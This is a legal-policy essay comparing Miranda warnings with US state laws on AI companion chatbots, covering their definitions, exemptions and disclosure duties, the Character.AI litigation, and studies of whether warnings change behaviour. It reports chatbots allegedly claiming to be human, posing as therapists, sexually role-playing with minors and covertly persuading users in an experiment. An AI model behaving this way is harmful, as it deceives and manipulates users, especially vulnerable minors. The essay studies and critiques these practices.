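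No disclaimer defeats the claim of defective design. Conway was willing to treat the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design rather than to the ideas its characters expressed. The design complaints included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and appearing to type. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the companies "could have designed these products differently".

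Product liability lawyers have long argued over whether a warning can make up for a bad design. In its 1965 summary of American tort law, the American Law Institute said that a product is not defective if it carries a warning and is safe when people follow the warning. By 1998 the Institute had changed its position, saying that a manufacturer should remove a danger if it reasonably can, because some users will not notice or heed a warning. Stuntz's argument about interrogation has much the same structure.

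No court decided whether Character.AI was defective, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Goldman had cautioned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

### New York's list of forbidden features

A legislature can regulate conduct without waiting for such lawsuits. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), usually written S9051B. Starting January 1, 2027, it will prohibit operators from providing users under 18 with any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The table sets some of Garcia's allegations beside the two kinds of law.

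| Allegation in *Garcia* | What a "not human" notice does | What S9051B does for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Characters insisted they were real people | Contradicts them | Bans any suggestion that the AI is human or alive, even as a fictional character |
| A character posed as a therapist | Casts doubt on the claim | Bans any claim to a professional relationship with the user |
| Characters engaged in sexual role play | Nothing | Bans output that describes sexually explicit conduct |
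| The app did not confirm users' ages | Nothing | Requires an age check before the operator offers a banned feature |

The remaining bans include those on flattery, appeals to emotion, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret. The attorney general can extend the bans to other features that simulate companionship and can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

New York's law voids any contract term that tries to waive liability under it, so an operator cannot escape liability by having a teenager click "I agree". A suspect, by contrast, can waive Miranda's protection. The New York law also avoids the actual-knowledge gap in California's notice rule for minors, because operators must keep the banned features off for every user until they have used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. The user's own word is not enough.

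The 2025 notice law stays in force alongside the bans. Other states combine notices and bans in a single law, as Washington does with its ban on chatbots claiming to be human. California's SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images in chats with minors. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California added another law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they have tried to eliminate those risks, and submit to an independent audit. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their ordinary consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

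Rules about conduct bring back a difficulty that Warren had tried to escape, because somebody has to decide what counts as going too far. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, for example, that an earlier draft covered flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. Without that qualification, a homework tutor may break the law by telling a 15-year-old she has asked a smart question. The law probably covers a tutor that can talk about anything, since it applies to any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, with exceptions for systems such as customer service bots that cannot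 leave their subject.

Precise wording does not prevent every mistake either. One ban, for example, clearly prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make it harder for the chatbot to build false intimacy. Read literally, though, the ban also means that if a girl mentions on Monday that she has thought about hurting herself, the chatbot cannot take this into account on Tuesday. A badly designed notice usually does less harm than this.

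Companies can also object that limiting what a chatbot may say limits speech. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, Character Technologies argued that changing the way its chatbots interact would violate its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. If higher courts decide that it is, bans on opinions and flattery will be harder to defend than a duty to display one factual sentence.

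### Did the notices delay the bans?

California offers the best evidence that a disclosure law can hinder stricter regulation. Industry groups backed a weakened SB 243, which no longer required independent audits, as an alternative to a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter bill on the same day. He could say he had acted on the problem, which is how Stuntz would expect a weak rule to block a stronger one.

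If SB 243 did get in the way, it did so only briefly, since independent audits returned within a year in the law that Newsom signed in September 2026. He might have vetoed the stricter bill anyway, because he objected that it could amount to a total ban on minors' use of conversational AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State later raised a similar objection to S9051B, calling it unworkable.

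In New York, the notices seem to have prepared the way for the bans. Lawmakers had approved the notices by May 2025, along with a duty to refer suicidal users to crisis hotlines (WSKG, 2025). Senators introduced S9051B less than three months after operators had to start complying, and both houses had passed it by early June 2026. The bill borrows the notice law's definition of an AI companion and widens it. Alex Bores, who had defended the notices, sponsored the Assembly version.

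The order of events does not prove that the first law led to the second. Hochul gave "too many tragic incidents" as a reason for acting (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*), and she presented the law as building on the state's earlier restrictions on addictive social media feeds (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). New York might have protected children from chatbots in this way even without the notice law, but that law plainly did not satisfy legislators for long.

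Legislatures can build on their earlier work every year, while the Supreme Court waits for suitable cases and is reluctant to disturb its precedents. The political influence of the people being protected matters at least as much. Bereaved parents testify before Congress, and few politicians want to oppose them. People under arrest have no comparable influence, which may explain the slow progress on interrogation better than anything in Miranda does.

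This gives adult users of AI companions more reason to worry than children have. Once a New York operator has established that a user is over 18, S9051B lets it offer flattery and simulated affection. The user's remaining protections are mainly a notice every three hours and a referral to a crisis hotline. If an adult later complains that the chatbot exploited her loneliness, the company can produce a log of hundreds of notices that she saw and dismissed. A court might treat that log as Kennedy treated Thompkins's form. Utah's safe harbor avoids part of this danger because it shields a company only from claims about missing disclosures. Other legislatures could avoid it by stating in their notice laws that a notice is no defense to a claim about what the chatbot did next.

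## Whether fixed triggers make the law predictable

A fixed duty to warn is supposed to let police officers, or companies, know before they act whether their actions are lawful. White, joined by Harlan, dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Miranda. He wrote that nobody could defend the new rule as a "bright line" that let the authorities judge in advance whether they could safely question a suspect. He also did not expect it to save judges any time.

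In his dissent, White listed four questions that the decision left open: whether the suspect was in custody, whether he spoke spontaneously or in response to interrogation, whether he effectively waived his rights, and whether prosecutors could use physical evidence, such as a gun, that the police found because of an unlawful interrogation. White thought these questions were "certain to prove productive of uncertainty". Earlier in the dissent, he had mentioned other ways to reduce hidden coercion, including transcripts, observers and specific time limits. A four-hour limit, for example, would be a brighter line than custody because an officer can check the time.

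All four questions later reached the Supreme Court.

### Custody

A man in a locked cell is clearly in custody, but custody was harder to determine in *Berkemer v. McCarty* (1984). An Ohio state trooper stopped McCarty for weaving on an interstate highway and saw that he had trouble standing. The trooper then decided to charge him but did not tell him so. He asked whether McCarty had been using intoxicants, and McCarty said he had drunk two beers and smoked several joints of marijuana. The trooper questioned him again at the county jail and got more incriminating answers. Nobody gave McCarty Miranda warnings at the roadside or at the jail.

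The Court excluded what McCarty said at the jail but not what he said at the roadside. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that traffic stops are usually brief and public, so a driver does not feel completely at the mercy of the police. The test was how a reasonable person in McCarty's position would have understood the situation, so the trooper's unspoken plan to arrest him was irrelevant.

Marshall praised the clarity of the Miranda rule in the same opinion, and relied on it to reject an exception for minor offenses, because an officer at the scene often cannot tell how serious the charge will be. But he conceded that the police and lower courts would occasionally have difficulty deciding when custody began. Requiring warnings at every traffic stop, or only after a formal arrest, would have been clearer. Marshall thought the first rule would burden traffic enforcement for little benefit,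 and the second would let officers delay an arrest until they had finished their questions.

*J.D.B. v. North Carolina* (2011) made the reasonable person harder to imagine. A uniformed officer took a 13-year-old boy out of class to a conference room at his school in Chapel Hill. Police and school staff questioned him there, behind a closed door, for 30 to 45 minutes about two break-ins. They gave him no warnings and didn't tell him he was free to leave until he had confessed.

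The Court held, by five votes to four, that a child's age counts in deciding whether he was in custody, if the officer knew it or it would have been apparent to any reasonable officer. It sent the case back to the state courts to decide whether this boy had been in custody. Sotomayor, for the majority, thought officers needed only common sense to see that a seventh grader may feel bound to stay where an adult would leave. Alito replied in dissent that the Court was abandoning a "one-size-fits-all reasonable-person test". If age mattered, he saw no principled reason to ignore a suspect's intelligence, education or experience with the police, which are almost exactly the characteristics Warren had wanted judges to stop speculating about.

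### Interrogation and public safety

Police in Providence arrested Thomas Innis before dawn in January 1975. They suspected him of robbing one taxi driver with a sawed-off shotgun and of murdering another. Three officers each gave him Miranda warnings, and he asked for a lawyer. On the way to the station, one patrolman remarked to another that there was a school for handicapped children nearby, and "God forbid" one of them should find the gun. Innis interrupted and offered to show the officers where it was.

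The police had not asked the suspect in *Rhode Island v. Innis* (1980) a question. The Court held that interrogation also includes any words or actions that the police should know are reasonably likely to elicit an incriminating response, but decided by six votes to three that the patrolman's remark did not qualify. Justice Marshall mostly agreed with the definition but could not understand how the Court had reached that result under it. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who agreed with the result, complained that an officer would now have to judge a suspect's suggestibility in the short time available.

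In *New York v. Quarles* (1984), police clearly questioned a suspect who was in custody. A woman in Queens told two officers that an armed man had just raped her and gone into a supermarket. One of them caught Benjamin Quarles at the back of the store, found an empty holster on him, handcuffed him and asked where the gun was. Quarles nodded toward some cartons and said, "the gun is over there." The officer found the gun and only then read him his rights.

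The Court held, again by five votes to four, that prosecutors could use the answer because the officer had asked out of concern for public safety. Rehnquist admitted that the exception made the rule somewhat less clear, but believed that officers would distinguish "almost instinctively" between questions that protected the public and questions that gathered evidence. New York's highest court had found no sign of an emergency on the same record. The suspect was in handcuffs and surrounded by several officers, and it was after midnight. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have excluded the statement, though not the gun, and predicted "a finespun new doctrine" of hair-splitting distinctions.

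White joined the majority in *Innis*, *Quarles* and *Berkemer*, so he helped create some of the uncertainty he had forecast. He could fairly say, though, that *Miranda* had left him to choose between an unclear rule and an unreasonable one.

### The words of the warning

The wording of the warnings also produced cases, though White did not list it among his open questions. In Tampa in 2004, officers found a loaded handgun under a bed and arrested Kevin Powell, who was not allowed to own one. They used a form to tell him that he could talk to a lawyer "before answering any of our questions" and could use his rights at any time during the interview. The form did not expressly state that the lawyer could stay in the room. Powell signed it and admitted that the gun was his.

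The Florida Supreme Court found the form misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Florida v. Powell* (2010), by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the four warnings are "invariable", but that the police may choose the wording as long as it reasonably conveys the rights. She reasoned that someone who can use his right to a lawyer at any time during an interview can presumably have the lawyer there. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought an ordinary suspect would understand the form to promise only a consultation before the interview.

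Even the content of the warning is therefore partly a standard. A police department can remove doubt about its wording by copying a form that courts have already accepted, as Ginsburg expected most departments would. But a trooper can't use a form to determine whether a driver at the roadside is in custody.

The other two questions on White's list took longer to answer. In 2010, when Thompkins lost his case, the Court was still explaining what counts as a waiver. *United States v. Patane* (2004) settled whether prosecutors can use physical evidence, 38 years after White asked. A detective in Colorado started to warn Samuel Patane, who said he knew his rights. The detective did not finish the warning, and Patane told him where he kept a pistol. The Court admitted the pistol by five votes to four, without a majority opinion.

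### Whether the old test was any clearer

In 2000, the Supreme Court stopped Congress from restoring the voluntariness test. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, counted nearly 60 Supreme Court decisions on Miranda issues in 34 years, and credited White with predicting most of the issues "with remarkable prescience". The majority answered that experience suggested that test was even harder for officers to follow and for courts to apply consistently. Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, had no figures to support this and relied on the remark in *Haynes* about how difficult the line was to draw. His judgment still carries some weight, because he had spent much of his career limiting Miranda and had no obvious reason to overstate its merits.

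The number of Supreme Court cases does not settle whether Miranda made the law more predictable. Scalia's count comes to about 1.8 Miranda decisions a year, while Harlan's thirty-odd voluntariness opinions over three decades come to about one a year, which makes Miranda look less predictable. But the Court chooses its cases, and anyone who discounts its hard voluntariness cases as unrepresentative of ordinary ones should discount its hard Miranda cases too.

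O'Connor made a better argument for the old test in 1993. Under Miranda, she wrote, a judge must give yes-or-no answers on custody, interrogation and waiver, though these questions are often easier to answer by degrees. Under the old test, a judge weighs all the facts together and doesn't have to identify when a traffic stop became an arrest.

Fixed triggers help judges, but they help officers more by letting them know what they can safely do. Under Miranda, an officer who is unsure whether a suspect is in custody can give the warnings anyway. The trooper in Ohio and the investigators in Chapel Hill could each have removed most of the doubt about their cases in half a minute, though at the risk that the driver or the boy would stop talking. The voluntariness test offered no such precaution. An officer might shorten the interview or let the suspect sleep, and a judge could still find the confession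 involuntary. Early warnings are less useful for problems other than custody. In *Innis*, the police had already given the warnings three times, and the dispute was about what they had to stop doing once the suspect asked for a lawyer. In *Quarles*, the officer wanted an answer before the suspect had time to think about staying silent.

Lawmakers can fix the content of a warning and still leave its trigger to a standard, a distinction that the phrase "bright-line rule" tends to obscure. The content of the Miranda warnings has changed very little since 1966, but under these cases the trigger now depends on how a reasonable person, sometimes a reasonable child, would understand the situation, and on what an officer should know about the effect of his words.

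### What the companion chatbot laws cover

Many of the new chatbot laws describe the required notice in a sentence but can take a page to define the product that must carry it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, call this definition the most consequential difference among the twelve state laws, which otherwise have much in common.

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) separates chatbot definitions based on what a system can do, as in California, from those based on how it behaves, as in New York. Other definitions cover any chatbot open to the public and then list exclusions. Some bills base the definition on the developer's intent instead. The table compares the twelve laws, mostly following Tobey and colleagues' grouping.

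| State | Chatbots covered | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Those designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Customer service, efficiency and research tools, internal business use |
| California | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs, however the company markets them | Bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes, limited video game bots, some stand-alone voice assistants |
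| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Those that simulate human conversation and interaction | Business uses and narrow functions |
| Georgia, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Those with human-like features that sustain a relationship across several conversations | Business uses and narrow functions |
| Hawaii | As in Georgia | No exception for business uses |

New York's, California's and Hawaii's laws are already in force, and the others take effect during 2027.

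Lawyers who sort these definitions do not entirely agree on which states have the broadest language. Tobey and colleagues include Connecticut, while Eichen and Leong name only Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. They may be using slightly different criteria, but the disagreement could leave a chatbot company unsure whether it has to comply in Connecticut.

Trade groups disagree more openly about New York's approach. According to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly, the California Broadband & Video Association considers California's definition too broad and recommends New York's instead. But Gluck and Fryc classify California's AB 1064, the stricter children's bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, as following New York's model. Lima-Strong reports that Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, wrote of that bill's definition, "You'd be hard-pressed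 to find an AI tool that doesn't fit". So one group recommends as a narrower alternative much the same kind of definition that another says covers nearly everything. Lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate, and the two texts are not identical, but the disagreement is understandable because most modern assistants remember their users and will discuss personal matters.

A numerical threshold would be easier to apply. Gluck and Fryc list bills in Utah and Nebraska that cover only chatbots with at least a million monthly users, much as laws on frontier AI use thresholds of computing power and revenue. But coverage under those two bills also depends on whether the chatbot gives human-like responses and whether minors are likely to use it. A threshold of a million would also exclude a companion app with 900,000 devoted users.

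### Nebraska's exemptions

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) is the clearest test of whether careful drafting can solve the problem. It covers software that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". It then lists seven exemptions:

- tools primarily designed and marketed for developers or researchers
- features inside another application that is not itself a conversational AI service
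- systems designed for a narrow and discrete topic
- tools primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by businesses
- voice assistants for consumer devices
- systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes
- systems that a business uses solely for customer service

Deo (2026) praises this list in *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, arguing that a company can look at the statute "and quickly know whether it's covered". The article appeared on a website run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

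That is true for some companies. A bank whose chatbot only answers questions about accounts can rely on the last exemption. The question is harder for a company that offers a homework tutor, because mathematics may be a narrow and discrete topic but a whole high school curriculum probably is not. If the tutor chats about a student's weekend between exercises, the company's lawyer also has to consider whether the exemption depends on the tutor's design or on its actual conversations.

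The exemption for embedded features is clearer, but it apparently lets a company choose whether the law applies by deciding where to put its chatbot. Suppose a company offers the same chatbot in its own app and inside a photo-sharing app. Nebraska's law covers the first version and apparently exempts the second, although a teenager could have an identical conversation with either. White feared that the police would not know when the Miranda rule applied, whereas this company may know exactly when Nebraska's law does.

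Meeting the definition is also only the first trigger. A covered operator must give minors a notice that stays on the screen, or one at the start of each session and at least every three hours. But a user counts as a minor only if the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of it. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The test for minors resembles the Court's test in *J.D.B.*, except that a police officer can see the child being questioned.

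### Who wrote the exemptions

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service, which could benefit companies such as Meta and Google. Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and at a hearing in Hawaii its representative suggested changes to the bill's text. Transformer inferred from the similar wording that someone had coordinated the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" in its work with legislators.

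Six months later, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many of the state bills. It also reported that some of the bills enacted in 2026 contain language that will exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

Some of the bills ended up in forms the industry might not have wanted. Transformer expected Nebraska's LB 1185 to die in committee. LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026) records that legislators instead attached parts of it to a bill about farm data, and the exemption for embedded features became law with those parts. A committee had added the customer service exemption to LB 1185, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement*. Hawaii's bill had a long list of exclusions in February, but Tobey and colleagues find no exception for business or other narrow uses in the final law. Georgia's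 bill also passed. While it awaited the governor's signature, Whiteboard Advisors' *State policymakers move to regulate AI chatbots companions* (2026) noted that the bill put Meta and Google "squarely in scope".

Colorado tried to narrow the exemption. The original bill exempted embedded features in nearly the same words as Nebraska's (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). In May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed exempting a feature only if it was not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence, and was not part of a social media platform. Senators amended the bill again on the floor before it passed.

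The committee's version would be harder for a company to exploit than Nebraska's, but also harder to apply. Anyone can see that a chatbot sits inside another app, but determining whether its designers meant it to encourage emotional dependence may require internal documents and an expert witness. An exemption with a simple test therefore tends to favor companies that can redesign their products to meet it, while one that depends on purpose brings back the uncertainty White complained of.

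Companies have a legitimate interest in exemptions. Without them, a law on companion chatbots might cover a spreadsheet program that answers questions in full sentences. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) asked legislators for testable requirements based on concrete product features. That request is reasonable for a law that imposes penalties, even if such requirements suit the companies that design the features.

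### Why Utah narrowed its trigger

Utah changed its trigger after a year. Under its 2024 law, anyone providing the services of a state-regulated occupation had to tell customers prominently, at the start of the conversation, that they were dealing with generative AI. Electricians and psychologists had the same duty. Other businesses under the state's consumer laws had to disclose only if a customer asked.

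The 2025 amendment limited the opening notice to high-risk interactions. It defined these by the collection of sensitive information, such as health or financial data, and by advice, such as medical or legal advice, that someone might reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. It also specified that a customer's question to an ordinary seller must be clear and unambiguous.

Both changes seem meant to narrow an over-inclusive rule. The old rule required a notice even when it mattered little whether the customer was dealing with a person, and the amendment kept that requirement where a mistake could be serious. Requiring a clear question also protected sellers from liability for missing a vague hint.

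But the narrower trigger is less predictable. In 2024, a dentist's lawyer mainly had to decide whether the AI was helping to provide the dentist's services. Now, if the chatbot asks which tooth hurts and suggests how soon to come in, the lawyer must also decide whether this is the kind of information or advice that makes an interaction high-risk. It can be just as hard to tell whether a customer's question triggers disclosure. The Supreme Court held in *Davis v. United States* (1994) that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was too unclear a request to require police to stop an interrogation. In Utah, a customer's message that "maybe I should talk to a real person" may likewise be too unclear to require disclosure.

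The safe harbor reduces the effect on companies. A dentist who is unsure whether the disclosure duty applies can label the chatbot clearly from beginning to end without having to settle the question, much as a police officer can give Miranda warnings before knowing whether they are required.

### One assistant under three laws

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose assistant called Juno and advertises it for writing, research and planning. Juno remembers earlier conversations and sometimes asks about them. A 60-year-old widower first uses it to sort out his late wife's insurance, and after a few months he talks to it every evening about his day. He knows it is software. Suppose he lives first in New York, then in California, and then in Nebraska after its law takes effect on July 1, 2027.

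In New York, the first dispute is over what Juno does. It remembers him and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. If it also asks, unprompted, how he is coping with the anniversary of his wife's death, it shows all three kinds of behavior in the definition. The company would reply that it did not design Juno to simulate a relationship, and that Juno is exempt as a system primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The attorney general might then produce an advertisement inviting people to talk to Juno about anything. If the law covers Juno, the widower gets a notice every day and again every three hours, whatever he already knows. If the company stops Juno from asking unprompted questions about feelings, it has a good argument that the law does not apply.

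Whether California's law covers Juno depends on what Juno can do. His evenings with Juno are fairly good evidence that it can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. The business exemption probably doesn't apply, because people do not use Juno only for the listed business purposes. So the law most likely covers Juno, but he still gets no notice, because a reasonable person who has downloaded an advertised AI assistant would not take it for a human.

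Nebraska's definition does not mention relationships. Juno is open to the public, so the company can argue only that an assistant that drafts letters and plans trips does not "primarily" simulate conversation. That argument seems weak for a product people use by conversing with it. But the widower again gets no notice, because he is not misled. If he reaches Juno through a button in his photo-sharing app, the law probably does not apply at all.

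| Situation | New York | California | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the Juno app? | Disputed | Probably | Probably |
| Notice to the widower | Daily and every three hours, if covered | None | None |
| Juno inside a photo-sharing app | Same dispute | Probably covered | Probably exempt |
| Notice to a 15-year-old whose age the company knows, in the Juno app | Same as for the widower, if covered | AI disclosure, with a reminder at least every three hours | Constant label, or a notice at the start and every three hours |

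The last row leaves aside the separate bans that New York will apply to minors' companions from January 2027.

The company's lawyers would need only a few minutes to find out what each notice has to convey and how often. They would spend most of their time on the first row, whether the law covers Juno at all. They might advise the company to show everyone the strictest notice, as a cautious officer would, because this would cost little. But if the law covers Juno, the company has other duties too. California and Nebraska require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and Nebraska also requires privacy tools for minors and their parents. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) would require the company to estimate its users' ages and report annually to the attorney general. A police officer who warns someone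 unnecessarily loses half a minute and perhaps a confession, while a company that wrongly treats itself as covered takes on a whole compliance program, so the company has much more reason to argue about the definition.

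## What warnings have been shown to change

Warren thought a single warning from the interrogators would not be enough, so he also gave suspects the right to have a lawyer in the room. But suspects have to ask for the lawyer, and they usually decide whether to ask just after an officer has read them the warning. So in practice, this protection depends heavily on how they respond to the warning.

### How many suspects waive

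In the early 1990s, the sociologist Richard Leo spent more than 500 hours with the detectives of a large urban police department. He sat in on 122 interrogations by 45 detectives and watched recordings of 60 more. Every suspect he observed who was entitled to the warnings heard them word for word from a printed form. Of these, 78 percent waived their rights and 22 percent used them to end the questioning. Suspects with a felony record used their rights almost four times as often as those with no record, which fits Stuntz's view that the warnings mostly help experienced suspects.

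The detectives knew that Leo was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual. But Paul Cassell, a law professor at the University of Utah and a leading critic of Miranda, got a similar result with Bret Hayman. In their 1994 sample of cases from Salt Lake County, about 84 percent of warned suspects waived their rights.

These figures do not measure what the warnings change. If 10 in 100 suspects would have refused to talk without a warning, and 22 refuse after hearing one, the warning has changed 12 decisions. If all 22 would have refused anyway, it has changed none. To find out how many decisions the warnings change, a police department would have to withhold them from a random half of its suspects, and it could not use those suspects' confessions.

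The warnings may also have changed the police. In a companion article, *The Impact of Miranda Revisited*, Leo (1996) argued that the decision had a civilizing influence on detectives and made the public more aware of its rights. He thought it also pushed detectives to develop subtler and apparently more effective ways of getting suspects to talk.

### How well suspects understand

*An Analysis of Miranda Warnings and Waivers* (Rogers, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 560 warnings used by police departments and found that wording and sentence complexity varied dramatically between jurisdictions. A later count, described by the Massachusetts Bar Association, found 866 versions in 945 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 408 words. An officer speaking at an ordinary pace would need about 8 seconds to read the shortest and almost three minutes to read the longest. Some versions are simple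 enough for a child in primary school, while others require a university education, far more than Ernesto Miranda had when he left school halfway through the ninth grade.

Warnings written for children are often longer. Rogers, Hazelwood and colleagues examined 122 of them in *The Comprehensibility and Content of Juvenile Miranda Warnings* and found lengths from 52 to 526 words. With the waiver and other material included, the longest came to 1,020 words. The drafters presumably wanted to explain the rights more fully, but a frightened 13-year-old is unlikely to follow a thousand words.

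Comprehension tests show that a correct warning can leave a suspect badly informed. Around 1980, the psychologist Thomas Grisso asked juveniles and adults to explain each of the four warnings in their own words, and 55 percent of the juveniles and 23 percent of the adults completely misunderstood at least one. Researchers later gave recently arrested people at a Texas county jail warnings of different lengths and reading levels, some aloud and some in writing. Comprehension of most versions was surprisingly low.

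Rogers also looked for false beliefs that suspects might already hold. About three in ten of the defendants he questioned thought a prosecutor could use their silence as evidence against them, as did a slightly larger share of college students. The standard warning does not correct this belief, because it tells suspects that they may remain silent and that the prosecution can use what they say, but not whether it can use their silence.

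These results weaken Warren's claim that a warning is a "clearcut fact". A judge can easily verify that an officer read the form aloud, but this does not show that the suspect knew his rights afterwards. Whenever a defendant argues that he did not understand, the judge must again speculate about what he knew, which Warren wanted to avoid.

### Lost confessions and convictions

If the warnings worked as Warren hoped, some guilty suspects would keep quiet and go free. Cassell (1996), in *Miranda's Social Costs*, tried to estimate how many, using studies that compared confession rates in particular cities before and after the decision. He concluded that the share of suspects who confessed had fallen by about 16 percentage points, and estimated that prosecutors needed a confession to convict in 24 percent of cases. Multiplying the two figures, he estimated that 3.8 percent of convictions for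 serious crimes were lost.

Schulhofer reviewed the same evidence and estimated that the confession rate fell by much less, about 4 percentage points, and that prosecutors needed the confession in 19 percent of cases.

| | Fall in confession rate | Cases that need a confession | Convictions lost | Per 10,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassell | 16 points | 24% | 3.8% | 380 |
| Schulhofer | 4.1 points | 19% | 0.78% | 78 |

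Both calculations assume that the lost confessions were as likely to matter as any others. The two men disagreed about which city studies were good enough to use and about how much of the fall had other causes, since the late 1960s also brought rising crime and several other new rules for the police. Schulhofer treated his 0.78 percent as an upper limit for the years just after 1966 and thought the police had since adapted, leaving social costs he called "vanishingly small".

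Cassell later turned to clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that the police count as solved. These dropped sharply in the late 1960s and did not recover. He and the economist Richard Fowles attributed much of the drop to Miranda. Critics replied that police departments had changed how they recorded crimes and clearances, and that the number of crimes was growing faster than the number of detectives. The national trend has too many possible causes to settle a dispute about a few percentage points.

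*The Practical Consequences of the Miranda Rule* reports that Leo and the law professor George Thomas concluded in a later review that Miranda had "exerted a negligible effect" on police officers' ability to get confessions. They found that its practical benefits as a protection against coercion were also negligible. One of their explanations was that suspects already know their rights from television and waive them anyway.

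Harlan had called the new rules "hazardous experimentation". The hazard was tiny by Schulhofer's figures, and by Cassell's it was modest as a percentage but large in absolute terms. Cassell calculated that about 28,000 arrests for violent crime a year ended without a conviction because of Miranda. Harlan's fear looks exaggerated on most of the evidence, but a reader who accepts Cassell's number and thinks the warnings protect hardly anyone could reasonably say Harlan was right.

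His objection that nobody could predict the effect was stronger. Thirty years later, two careful scholars who reviewed the same studies still reached estimates that differed by a factor of five. The Court had contributed to this disagreement by changing the law everywhere at once. Researchers had no similar police departments still working under the old rules, so they could only compare one year with another.

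### The general case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think the disappointing record of police warnings is typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a 2014 book, they discuss mortgage papers, medical consent forms, website terms and many other disclosures, and conclude that laws requiring one party to inform another rarely work.

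Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure depends on a series of steps, and that a failure at any of them defeats its purpose. A legislature has to choose the information that people need, the company has to present it fairly, and the recipient has to notice it, understand it, and use it in a decision that she may not want to spend time on. In their view, shorter forms in plainer English help less than reformers expect because the underlying decision is often complicated. Each notice may be brief, but a person meets too many in a day to attend to all of them.

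Like Stuntz, they think a weak rule can displace a stronger one. Requiring a notice lets a legislator claim to have acted, without spending public money or offending an industry, and lets a company point to the notice when a customer complains.

Richard Craswell, a law professor at Stanford, argued in a 2013 article that critics of mandatory disclosure were using the wrong measure of success. Some disclosures are meant to change what sellers offer, and these can work even if few buyers read them. For example, after the Food and Drug Administration required food labels to list trans fats in 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes, so shoppers who never looked at a label also ate less trans fat. Craswell also argued that a disclosure that costs very little may be worthwhile even if it helps only a few people, and that it should be compared with whatever a legislature could realistically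 do instead.

The second of these replies is a better defense of chatbot notices than the first. A food company could earn a better label by removing the trans fat, but a companion app company has to display the same "not human" notice whether it respects its users or exploits them, so the notice gives it no reason to change the product. But the notice costs little to display, and it is so short and simple that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaints about length and complexity hardly apply. If such a notice fails, the likelier reason is that the user already knew the chatbot was not human.

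### Telling people what they already know

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested AI labels on 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty to identify chatbots took effect. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

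One group saw no label. Before the chat, a second group saw a card identifying the content as AI-generated, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. Afterwards, 97.8 percent of the second group recalled the label. Support for the policies rose by about the same amount in both groups, 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

A small experiment can miss a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether they could rule out effects larger than a threshold they had set in advance. They ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

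The probable explanation is that participants already knew what the label disclosed. In every group, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The unlabeled group had 509 members, so a label could have informed at most about ten of them. Nearly 30 percent of that group falsely remembered seeing a label.

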